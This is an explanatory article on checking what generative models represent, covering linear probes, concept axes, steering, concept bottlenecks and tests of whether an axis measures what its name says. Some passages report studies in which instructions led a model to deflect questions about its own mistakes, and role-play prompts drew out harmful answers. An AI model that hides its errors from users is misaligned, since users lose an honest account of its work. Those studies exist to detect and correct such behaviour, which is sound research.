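# Named Concepts and Discovered Features: Two Ways to Check What a Generative Model Represents

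## What does it mean to check what a generative model represents?

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new material of the same kind, such as text, images, music or moves in a game. The best-known ones are language models. Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs* explains that a language model turns chunks of text, called tokens, into numbers and passes these through layers of artificial neurons, the last of which produces the next token. Training sets the rules by which each layer transforms its numbers, and no programmer writes them, so an engineer can inspect every number in the network and still not know what any of them stands for.

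An auditor might want to know whether a model that ranks job applicants encodes their sex, or whether anything inside a music generator corresponds to tempo. One way to find out is to list concepts and look for each of them in the network. Another is to use an algorithm to find the network's recurring patterns and then work out what they mean. Both approaches depend on a definition of what it means for a network to represent something, and most researchers use a geometric one.

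### Activations and directions

For each input, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called its activation. We can treat this list as the coordinates of a point in a space that has one dimension for each neuron in the layer (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025). In large language models, this space has thousands of dimensions.

*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an imaginary network with three neurons. Researchers give it many texts about cats, average the activations and get (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from the origin to that point is a direction, perhaps the cat direction. To check whether a new text involves cats, they measure how far its activation extends along the arrow. If $x$ is the activation and $f$ is the arrow scaled to length one, this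 measurement is the dot product $f^{\top}x$.

The assumption behind this is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split it into two parts: an activation breaks down into features that one can understand independently of one another, and each feature has its own direction. An activation is then a weighted sum,

$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

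where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the strength with which the feature is present. Only this last step is linear. Whether a text is sarcastic is surely a complicated function of its words, and the hypothesis allows for that. It holds only that, once the network has computed the answer, it stores the answer along a line.

One reason to expect features to be stored as directions is that most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers and then applies a simple non-linear function, so it can pick out a feature stored along a direction in one step. As Elhage and colleagues point out, a feature stored in some curved arrangement would take several layers to retrieve. Another reason is the old finding that subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one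 for "queen", though this finding is less robust than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recall that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on such analogies and below 30% on a larger benchmark.

"Linear" also has several meanings. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three: a simple classifier can read the concept from the activation, pushing the activation along the concept's direction changes the output (steering), and the whole activation is a sum of such directions. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

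The strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, looks false. Lee and colleagues collect counterexamples, including numbers that lie on a spiral and token positions that a recurrent network stores in concentric shells. The most studied case is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models arrange the seven days in a circle and that two of the models use the circle for calendar arithmetic. A single axis running from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighbouring days at opposite ends.

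The weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are directions, has plenty of support. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not a direction does not contradict it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Lee and colleagues are stricter and say that anyone who claims a concept is linearly represented should name the model, the layer, the exact definition of the concept and the data.

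How a concept is defined can determine whether a check finds it. Researchers looked for the state of the board inside a network trained on records of the game Othello. Small classifiers that had to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. An auditor who had tested only black and white would have concluded that the network represents the board poorly, or at least not linearly, when in fact it represented the pieces relative to the player to move.

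### Decodable, used, complete

An audit report that finds a concept "in" a model may be making a claim about decodability, use or completeness, and each kind of claim needs different evidence.

A concept is decodable if one can recover it from the activations. Lee and colleagues define this for the linear case. Fix a model, a layer and a distribution $D$ of inputs, and let $y$ be the correct label for the concept. The concept is linearly represented if there are weights $W$ and an offset $b$ such that

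$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\ell(Wx+b,\; y)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

that is, if some linear readout of the activation $x$ gets the label right with an average error $\ell$ below a chosen tolerance. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled activations, which has to do well on examples it has not seen. A powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself, so a high score needs controls. A low score from a linear probe proves less than one might think. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones did, in several languages. The structure had been there all along, just not in a form that a linear probe recovers well.

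A model uses its representation of a concept if changing the representation changes the output in the way that a change in the concept should. This is a causal claim, so showing it requires an intervention. Even a perfectly accurate probe is not enough, because a layer can contain information that no later layer uses.

The weekday circle shows how much the information that can be read from a representation can differ from what the model uses. Engels and colleagues had noticed that a phrase indicating an early hour shifts a day's representation slightly towards the day before, and a late hour shifts it towards the day after, as if the circle were a continuous clock. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, with sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. The shift was real but at most 6.3 degrees,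 while neighbouring days lie roughly 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They then gave the model sentences that break off just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and pushed the activation along the circle towards the next or the previous day. This barely changed the predicted hour. A push of the same size in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early hours, changed it by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day and uses it, but in a direction off the circle. An auditor who read the hour from the circle would have been reading something only weakly correlated with the representation the model uses.

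The experiment is also evidence against treating the circle as a continuous variable. When Gupta and colleagues steered around it at an early layer, the model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as expected if the days are seven separate states. Ordinary text did not produce points in the gaps either. They found no sign that the model has the intermediate values suggested by a smooth curve through the seven points.

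Completeness is the claim that the chosen concepts leave out nothing important. An auditor can establish decodability and use for one concept at a time, and Lee and colleagues' definition requires someone to specify that concept, as the label $y$, before the test can begin. A claim of completeness also covers everything that nobody specified. To support it, an auditor would have to measure the residual, the part of the activation that the chosen concepts don't account for, and show that the model can do without it. One way is to rebuild each activation from the chosen concepts alone, let the model continue from the rebuilt version and compare the outputs. Even a close match covers only the inputs that the auditor tried, and "important" needs a stated threshold, since a small residual may matter a great deal on rare inputs.

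A correct account of each part of a model does not guarantee a complete account of what the parts do together. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a deliberately silly example from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. In his example, a neuron that responds to pointed objects looks harmless, but combined with a neuron for socks, it could be part of a plan to take over the world.

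### Why a list of axes is seldom a basis

A named axis is a direction to which people have assigned a concept in advance, and it is tempting to call a set of such axes a basis. In mathematics a basis is a set of directions from which one can build every point in the space, each in exactly one way. A layer with 4,000 dimensions needs exactly 4,000 independent directions for that. Twenty named axes describe a 20-dimensional slice, and the activation is

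$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{20} a_i v_i + r$$

where $v_i$ are the named axes and $r$ is the residual, for which the other 3,980 dimensions leave ample room.

If the cat direction is the only named axis in the three-neuron network, an input with activation (0.8, 0.9, 0.35) gets the same cat reading as the average cat text at (0.8, 0, 0.35). The reading does not include the 0.9 on the second neuron, even though that is larger than the cat component's entire length of about 0.87.

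Named axes also tend to overlap. A dot product gives the true weight $a_i$ only if the axes are at right angles. If the axis for "polite" points in nearly the same direction as the axis for "formal", a text can get a high politeness reading just because it is formal.

A longer list may not close the gap, because a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Sharing dimensions causes interference, since an active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. The interference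 is small if features are rarely active together, and the number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimensions. But several mixtures of features can then add up to the same activation, so the auditor can't break it into features in only one way, as they could with a basis.

A layer's neurons form a true basis that no auditor chose. Researchers largely stopped interpreting neurons one by one because many responded to unrelated things, and superposition became the standard explanation. That explanation is now disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that weak tools and fixable design faults made neurons look more tangled than they are. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases and estimates that roughly 90% of these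 cases in one open language model have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Even if most neurons are single-purpose, superposition can still occur elsewhere in the network. A language model has to fit tens of thousands of tokens into a few thousand dimensions. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Liu, Liu and Gore, who found that the token vectors in the output layers of several model families overlap about as much as geometry predicts. Mostly single-purpose neurons would give auditors a full set of coordinates, but someone would still have to find out what each coordinate means, and Nanda's worry about combinations would remain.

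### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) treats asking whether a model represents a particular concept and asking which concepts it represents as different tasks. In the first task, the researcher supplies the concept, and the method detects it in a text, steers the model towards it or removes it. The paper's examples include deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player and making a model more sycophantic. In the second, the researcher has a criterion and needs a method that proposes candidate concepts. For example, the researcher might ask which concepts a language model represents after it has written the first line of a poem, or which concepts predict how many people will click on a headline.

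Peng and colleagues drew the distinction to defend sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large dictionary of directions without concept labels. Sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple baselines in large benchmarks where the concept was always an input. A concept bottleneck, a layer whose units each predict one concept from a fixed list, also belongs on the input side, because someone has to write the list before training.

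A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, a definition Peng and colleagues give in a footnote. The concept may still be familiar. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks. Similarly, an auditor might understand "mine" and "yours" but never think of using them to describe an Othello board.

Peng and colleagues define a concept by a description in ordinary language, so a feature counts as an answer only once a person or language model has put it into words. Elhage and colleagues deliberately kept their notion of a feature broader. If a network that predicts protein shapes detects a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed, that should count as a feature even though nobody can name it yet. A list of concepts written in advance will miss such a feature, and a discovery method might find it but still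 leave it without a usable label.

The distinction between the two tasks is also not sharp. Peng and colleagues grant that sparse autoencoders may yet prove good at handling known concepts, and that some researchers think known-concept problems matter most. A concept discovered by a method can also then be studied as a known one. Once a method has proposed "surprise", a researcher can label the headlines for surprise directly and check whether it predicts clicks, without using the network again. Discovery therefore tolerates unreliable features fairly well. A feature that fires on only some surprising headlines can still suggest the right hypothesis, but it would miss the others if used as a surprise detector.

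## How is a named axis built and read?

To build a named axis, a researcher chooses a concept, collects inputs that show it and inputs that don't, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. The main methods differ in how they compute a direction from the two sets of activations.

### Difference of means

The simplest method is to subtract one average from the other. If $\mu^+$ is the mean activation of the examples with the concept and $\mu^-$ the mean of those without it, the axis is

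$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $\hat v$ is the same arrow scaled to length one. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) describes a "smile vector" of this kind for models that generate faces. Adding it to the list of numbers from which the model draws a face makes the face smile. The first attempts at it also picked up gender, because smiling and gender were correlated in the labelled photographs.

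A toy version shows how this happens. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, (smiling, male), each either 0 or 1. Of the smiling examples 20% are male, and of the others 60%. The two means are (1, 0.2) and (0, 0.6), so the difference is (1, −0.4), and scaling it to length one gives about (0.93, −0.37). The dot product with this axis gives each face its "smiling" score:

| Face | Activation | Score |
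|---|---|---|
| Smiling woman | (1, 0) | 0.93 |
| Smiling man | (1, 1) | 0.56 |
| Non-smiling woman | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Non-smiling man | (0, 1) | −0.37 |

The last two people are both not smiling, but their scores differ by 0.37, which is 40% of the difference that a smile makes. Changing a face along the axis has the same problem, because adding (1, −0.4) to the non-smiling man gives (1, 0.6), a smiling face that is also less male.

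The difference of means correctly includes sex, because the two groups differ in sex as well as in smiling. One remedy is to balance the examples. *Sampling Generative Networks* reports that duplicating images until both attributes were balanced removed the gender bias, and *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) likewise balanced smiling across the examples for other facial attributes. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (2021) generalises this to equal numbers of examples for every combination of $m$ attributes. That requires $2^m$ groups, or about a trillion for the 40 attributes in CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs that much of this work uses. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) instead adjusts the axes after they are built, using a training penalty on axes that are not at right angles to each other.

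Balancing works only for attributes that somebody has labelled. A researcher can remove sex from the smiling axis if the images are labelled by sex, but cannot remove a correlate that nobody thought to label.

### Probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe gets its direction from a classifier instead. For a yes-or-no concept, the researcher fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p(\text{concept} \mid x) = \sigma(w^{\top}x + b)$$

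matches the labels, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight vector $w$ then serves as the axis. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared such probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, since they take measurements without affecting the model. In one image classifier, a probe's error in naming the image's category fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the end of the network. A later layer can't contain more information about the image than the pixels do. The probes were measuring how accessible the information was to a linear classifier.

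On the smiling data, a probe does better than the difference of means. The first coordinate predicts the label perfectly, so the classifier that separates the groups by the widest margin has weights (1, 0) and does not use sex.

Classifiers have a different weakness, which *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains. Suppose the concept lies along (1, 0), while an unrelated feature lies along (0.6, 0.8) and varies independently of the concept. The difference of means points along (1, 0) because the unrelated feature averages out. The widest-margin classifier has weights (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles to the unrelated feature, so that feature doesn't affect the score. This direction is excellent for detecting the concept but poor for changing it, because moving the activation by (0.8, −0.6) adds 1.25 units of the concept but also removes 0.75 units of the unrelated feature.

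The problem also occurs in real networks. *The Geometry of Truth* compares truth axes built from true and false statements about cities. It added each axis to a language model's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards "true". A score of 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant the model was as confident as it was about true statements. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the classifier's axis scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although both separated true statements from false ones about equally well. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the gap nearly vanished (0.55 against 0.58).

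Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found a similar split in image classification networks, in cases where they could work out the true direction. For example, they pasted timestamps onto photographs of skin lesions so they could compare activations for the same photograph with and without the timestamp. At every convolutional layer of one network, on three datasets, the classifier's axis separated the two groups better, but an axis equivalent to the difference of means was closer to the true direction.

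A researcher can use $\Sigma^{-1}v$ to detect the concept and $v$ itself to change it, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects the detection direction for overlapping features.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the name "concept activation vector" for a classifier's axis in an image network. The user supplies examples of a concept, say striped textures, and the classifier learns to tell them from random images. In some of the experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. Kim and colleagues then asked whether the network's output depends on the concept, with a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Let $h(x)$ be the score for "zebra" that the later layers compute from the activation $x$. The sensitivity of that score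 to stripes is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla h(x)\cdot \hat v$$

that is, the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves a tiny step along the stripes axis. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs $X$ for which this rate is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X|}$$

A score of 0.9 would mean that a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score for nine photographs in ten. It wouldn't measure the size of the increase, since only the sign of $S$ counts. Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues typically refitted the vector 500 times against different random images and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from 0.5.

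A TCAV score is reliable only if its axis is. Suppose the later layers of the toy face network compute a "woman" score that is the male coordinate times −1. With the unbalanced smiling axis, $S$ is +0.37 for every face, so the TCAV score is 1. Smiling seems to matter for every face, although the output doesn't depend on it.

The choice of layer also affects which axis a probe finds. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probes for truth are most accurate in the middle layers of several language models. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), early-layer probes mostly pick up a direction that works for affirmative statements but gives the opposite answer for negated ones. At layer 7 of one model, this direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with about 10% for a direction that works for both kinds of statement. By the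 middle layers, the general direction accounted for the larger share. An auditor who fitted a "truth" axis at an early layer, using only affirmative statements, would get an axis that is accurate on those statements but reversed on negated ones.

### Reading and steering

Reading an axis means taking the dot product $s = \hat v^{\top}x$, also called the projection, which does not change the model. The score has no natural unit, and often no natural zero, so interpreting it requires comparing it with the scores of known examples.

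To steer, one replaces the activation with

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

and lets the remaining layers run. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the push, and a negative value pushes away from the concept. Steering reports what the model does when its activation moves that way. The result includes the effect of anything else the axis overlaps with, and a large enough push takes the activation to places where ordinary inputs never put it.

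Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues used both operations with an honesty axis in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). They wrote 50 scenarios in which a language model has made a specific mistake, such as overlooking a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario came with two sets of standing instructions that differed only in the last instruction, which told the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers averaged the activations over each response and trained a classifier to separate the honest responses from the dishonest ones. Its weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the difference of means. The researchers scaled the axis so that $\alpha = 1$ equals the distance between the two group averages along it.

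With the deflecting instructions in place, they compared a fixed push on every token with two methods that read the axis first. Let $\rho$ be a token's projection and $m$ the classifier's boundary between honest and dishonest. If $\rho \ge m$, both methods leave the token alone. If $\rho < m$, one method moves the projection to a fixed target on the honest side, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

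$$x' = x + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v$$

so tokens that are only slightly on the wrong side get only a slight push. At the best layers, all three methods raised honesty to between about 62 and 77 points out of 100, as judged by another language model, and the text stayed coherent. The fixed push did the most damage to the model's general abilities and made it repeat itself more in long conversations.

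### Axes for position, persona and emotion

In image generation, a researcher can define a concept by an operation on the picture, such as shifting it sideways. In *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations*, Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020) studied BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns a list of 128 random numbers, the latent code, into an image. They looked for axes in its latent space for horizontal position, vertical position and scale. They had no labels, so they generated an image, shifted it in small steps and searched at each step for a latent code that would produce the shifted version. Then they fitted an axis $u$ and an increasing function $g$ so that the change in $g(u^{\top}z)$ between two codes $z$ matched the size of the shift.

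The axes gave fairly precise control and also worked for categories of object that Plumerault and colleagues had not used to find them. The "vertical position" axis seems to capture more than the object's position, since it used a part of the code that affects the image's style more than the other two axes did. The researchers suspect the horizon is the reason, because the operation that gave the axis its name, shifting the whole picture up or down, moves the background along with the object.

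For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which an automated procedure extracts from a plain-language description of a character trait. Each vector is again a difference of means between two contrasting groups. Developers can use it to monitor the trait or, with negative $\alpha$, to suppress the trait if later training introduced it by accident. Follow-up work built ten such vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard model of human personality.

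Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built a much longer list for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one. If $\mu_e$ is the mean activation over the stories about emotion $e$, the vector is

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \mu_{e'}$$

They then removed from each vector the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, because these added noise. Each vector contrasts one emotion with the average emotion, so the 171 vectors sum to zero. Without further rescaling, a text's scores on them also sum to zero, so even a very emotional passage can't score high on all of them. The vectors distinguish between emotions and are not designed to measure emotionality in general.

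The readings followed meaning and not just wording. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" reading rose in the later layers.

Reading and steering also gave consistent results. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers turned its choices into chess-style ratings. Activities that scored high on the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (correlation 0.71). Steering with that vector while the model processed an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. For comparison, being trusted with something important had a rating of 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people had a rating of 583.

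A reading of "sad" doesn't show who is sad. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track the emotion relevant at each point in the text. Readings taken just before the model's reply predicted the reply's emotional tone better than readings at the end of the user's message, and the two had almost no correlation (0.11). Someone monitoring the model's side of the conversation therefore has to choose the position in the text as carefully as the layer.

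### Concept bottlenecks

The methods so far fit an axis to an existing network. With a concept bottleneck, the designer instead builds the concepts into the network. In the original version, for classifiers, one part of the network predicts a list of concepts from the input, and another predicts the label from those concepts alone.

For generation, no list of this kind is long enough, because hair colour, eye colour and skin tone don't determine a face. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, therefore added a channel for everything not on the list. For each listed concept $i$, their layer computes one vector for "present", $w_i^+$, one for "absent", $w_i^-$, and a probability $\hat c_i$ that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture

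$$w_i = \hat c_i\, w_i^+ + (1-\hat c_i)\, w_i^-$$

One reads the concept from $\hat c_i$ and steers by replacing $\hat c_i$ with the desired value. Training adds two penalties to the generator's usual objective. The first is for wrong concept predictions, and the second pushes the extra channel towards right angles with the concept vectors. The second penalty is meant to stop the extra channel from duplicating the listed concepts, but it can't guarantee this, because two vectors can be at right angles and still both encode whether the face is smiling.

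Ismail and colleagues measured control by switching on a concept in generated images that lacked it, then using a separate classifier to check whether the concept appeared in the new images. In a GAN with eight face attributes, this succeeded 25.6% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the better of two conventional methods. With 40 attributes, the success rates were 23.1% and 2.9%. This is a large improvement, but about three in four attempts still failed, even though the network was trained to have a unit for each concept.

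Training such a generator from scratch requires labelled images and a lot of compute. In 2025, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues fitted a bottleneck to pretrained generators in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*. They split the frozen generator in two and inserted a small network that converts the activation at that point into concept scores and an unlabelled remainder, then back into an activation. An image classifier labelled the generated images, so this stage needed no real photographs. The success rate for switching on a concept rose to about 47%.

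They also tried a simpler "concept controller", which only predicts concepts from the activation. They steered by searching for a small change to the activation that makes the controller predict the desired concepts, then generating the image from the changed activation. The search is run separately for each image, so this method has no fixed axis. It succeeded about 51% of the time.

The two kinds of bottleneck support different claims in an audit. If a generator was trained with a bottleneck, the concept scores are part of the computation that produces the image. A post-hoc predictor is trained to predict an outside classifier's output. The roughly 87% accuracy that Kulkarni and colleagues report measures agreement with such classifiers, and it shows that the concepts can be decoded from the activation. The steering results add causal evidence, but for the inserted bottleneck that evidence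 is about the modified generator.

### The Assistant Axis

For some axes, an algorithm finds a pattern first and researchers then name it. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied the helpful assistant, the character that a chatbot plays by default. They used a language model to help develop a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and hive. They then had three open models answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions, discarded the answers that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations for the rest.

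They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), an algorithm that finds the direction in which points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. PCA uses no concept labels, so the researchers named the first direction by looking at the roles at its ends. They found bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The model's ordinary answers, given without a role, lay close to the evaluator end. The later directions were harder to name, and the researchers put a question mark after each label for the third.

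They then defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means rather than as this first PCA direction. It is the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean over the roles that the model had fully adopted. They recommend this definition because the first PCA direction in another model might represent something else. At the middle layer of each model, the cosine similarity between the two directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) was above 0.71, so the angle between them was at most about 45 degrees. That is very close for a space with thousands of dimensions, and the two directions worked about equally well for steering.

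PCA showed that activations for these roles differ mainly in how closely the role resembles the assistant. People supplied the roles, the name and the final formula. PCA could find only variation that the 275 roles produced, and Lu and colleagues expect that the list missed some. On ordinary chat data, the directions from the role analysis explained between 19% and 34% of the variance in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the topic and wording of the response.

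As a control, the axis works well. Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for the projection and corrected only activations that fell below it:

$$x' = x - \hat v\,\min(\hat v^{\top}x - \tau,\; 0)$$

Doing this at several layers cut harmful answers to prompts that exploit role-play by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The axis is coarser when used to read the model, because the roles of angel and demon lie about equally far from the assistant, even though a model playing the demon gives more harmful answers.

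*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) also started with directions found by an algorithm, and used some of them as sliders for the image generator FLUX. Each slider was meant to change one recognisable thing. For each subject area, such as faces, an existing method used PCA to propose 64 sliders. The researchers picked the ten whose effects they could recognise and use, and an automatic procedure labelled them. The other 54 were also directions in which the generator's images vary, but the researchers couldn't interpret them or had no use for them.

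## How can one test that a named axis measures what its name says?

The unbalanced smiling axis perfectly separates smiling faces from non-smiling ones, but it also measures sex. High accuracy on the examples used to build an axis is therefore weak evidence that its name is right. Researchers use several other tests, which support different claims.

| Test | Result that fails the axis | Claim that a pass supports |
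|---|---|---|
| New kinds of data | Accuracy falls to chance or below | The reading is not specific to the original examples |
| Control task | The probe learns random labels almost as well as real ones | The probe is not just memorising |
| Untrained network | A probe does equally well on random weights | Training made the concept easier to read |
| Random example sets | Axes from random examples score as high | The result is not due to chance |
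| Correlated concepts | The reading changes when only the correlate changes | The axis does not measure that correlate |
| Steering | Random pushes change the behaviour as much | The behaviour depends on this direction in particular |
| Erasure | The behaviour stays the same without the direction | The model relies on the direction |
| Whole-activation patch | The axis has an effect where the whole activation has none | The effect uses a pathway that the model normally uses |
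| Leakage score | A bottleneck unit is more informative than its true label | The unit reports its concept and little else |

### New kinds of data

One can test an axis by fitting it on one kind of input and then, without refitting, measuring its accuracy on inputs with a different topic, wording or format. For a yes-or-no concept, the axis fails if its accuracy is near 50% or far below it. The early-layer truth axis, for example, scores far below 50% on negated statements because it gives reversed answers.

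Accuracy can also drop because all the new inputs score higher or lower than the old ones, even if the axis still ranks them correctly. AUROC avoids this problem because it needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so chance is 0.5.

Passing a test on new data doesn't rule out that the axis measures a correlate shared by the old and new data. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trained directions to change a language model's output and found that the training made the directions exaggerate the concept's effect. The exaggeration persisted on new prompts from one benchmark in 223 of the 224 cases where it was possible, but it often disappeared when the new sentences had a different construction. Testing an axis on different kinds of examples is therefore much stronger than testing it on more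 of the same kind.

### Control tasks

A probe for parts of speech can do well by recognising words. If it learns that "walk" is usually a verb, it can label "walk" correctly without any information about the grammar of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far memorisation of this kind can get a probe. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, drawn from 45 tags in roughly their real proportions, and labelled every occurrence of the word with it. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which tag. They then defined

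$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual method for keeping such probes simple, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

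Later work criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that the task gives "love" the same tag everywhere, although the word is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best strategy is then just to look up each word's tag, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. Replacing the trained model with a random one substantially lowered this accuracy for all three probing methods tested, so it must also depend on how easily the activations reveal which word is present.

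Researchers still use the test; *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, applies it to part-of-speech probes. For a truth axis built from statements about cities, one could give each city a random label. If the probe learned those labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy might come from recognising the cities. High selectivity would rule that out, but the axis could still measure something correlated with truth, just as the smiling axis measures sex even though it doesn't memorise faces.

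### Untrained networks and random examples

One test is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network and compare the accuracies. Even a network with random weights passes on a lot of information about its input, so if the probe does equally well on the untrained copy, its accuracy is no evidence that the network learned the concept.

Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced the layers that add context with untrained ones. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy with the untrained layers, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% on its second. The second layer seems to fail the test on accuracy, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained layers, so the probe relied less on word identity in the trained network. An auditor who ran only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion. Accuracy differed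 more for the grammatical links between words, at 79.9% with the untrained layers, 89.7% on the first trained layer and 84.5% on the second.

One can guard against chance results, as TCAV does, by comparing the named axis with axes built from random images. In a layer with 4,000 dimensions, a linear classifier can perfectly separate almost any two groups of 30 images, whatever they show, because there are far more dimensions than images. A "stripes" axis fails the test if its score falls within the range of the random axes' scores. The unbalanced smiling axis would probably pass, since its two groups differ systematically.

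One can also check whether different examples of a concept produce the same axis. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, draw two non-overlapping sets of images of the same concept, build an axis from each and compute the cosine similarity of the two axes. A low similarity means that the axis depends heavily on the choice of examples. A high similarity shows that the axis is reproducible, but a confounded axis can be reproducible too.

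### Correlated concepts

One can test whether an axis responds to a particular correlate of its named concept by changing the correlate while holding the concept fixed. The score should stay the same. The smiling axis fails this test because its score depends on sex. One should also change the concept while holding the correlate fixed, to check that the score responds to the concept.

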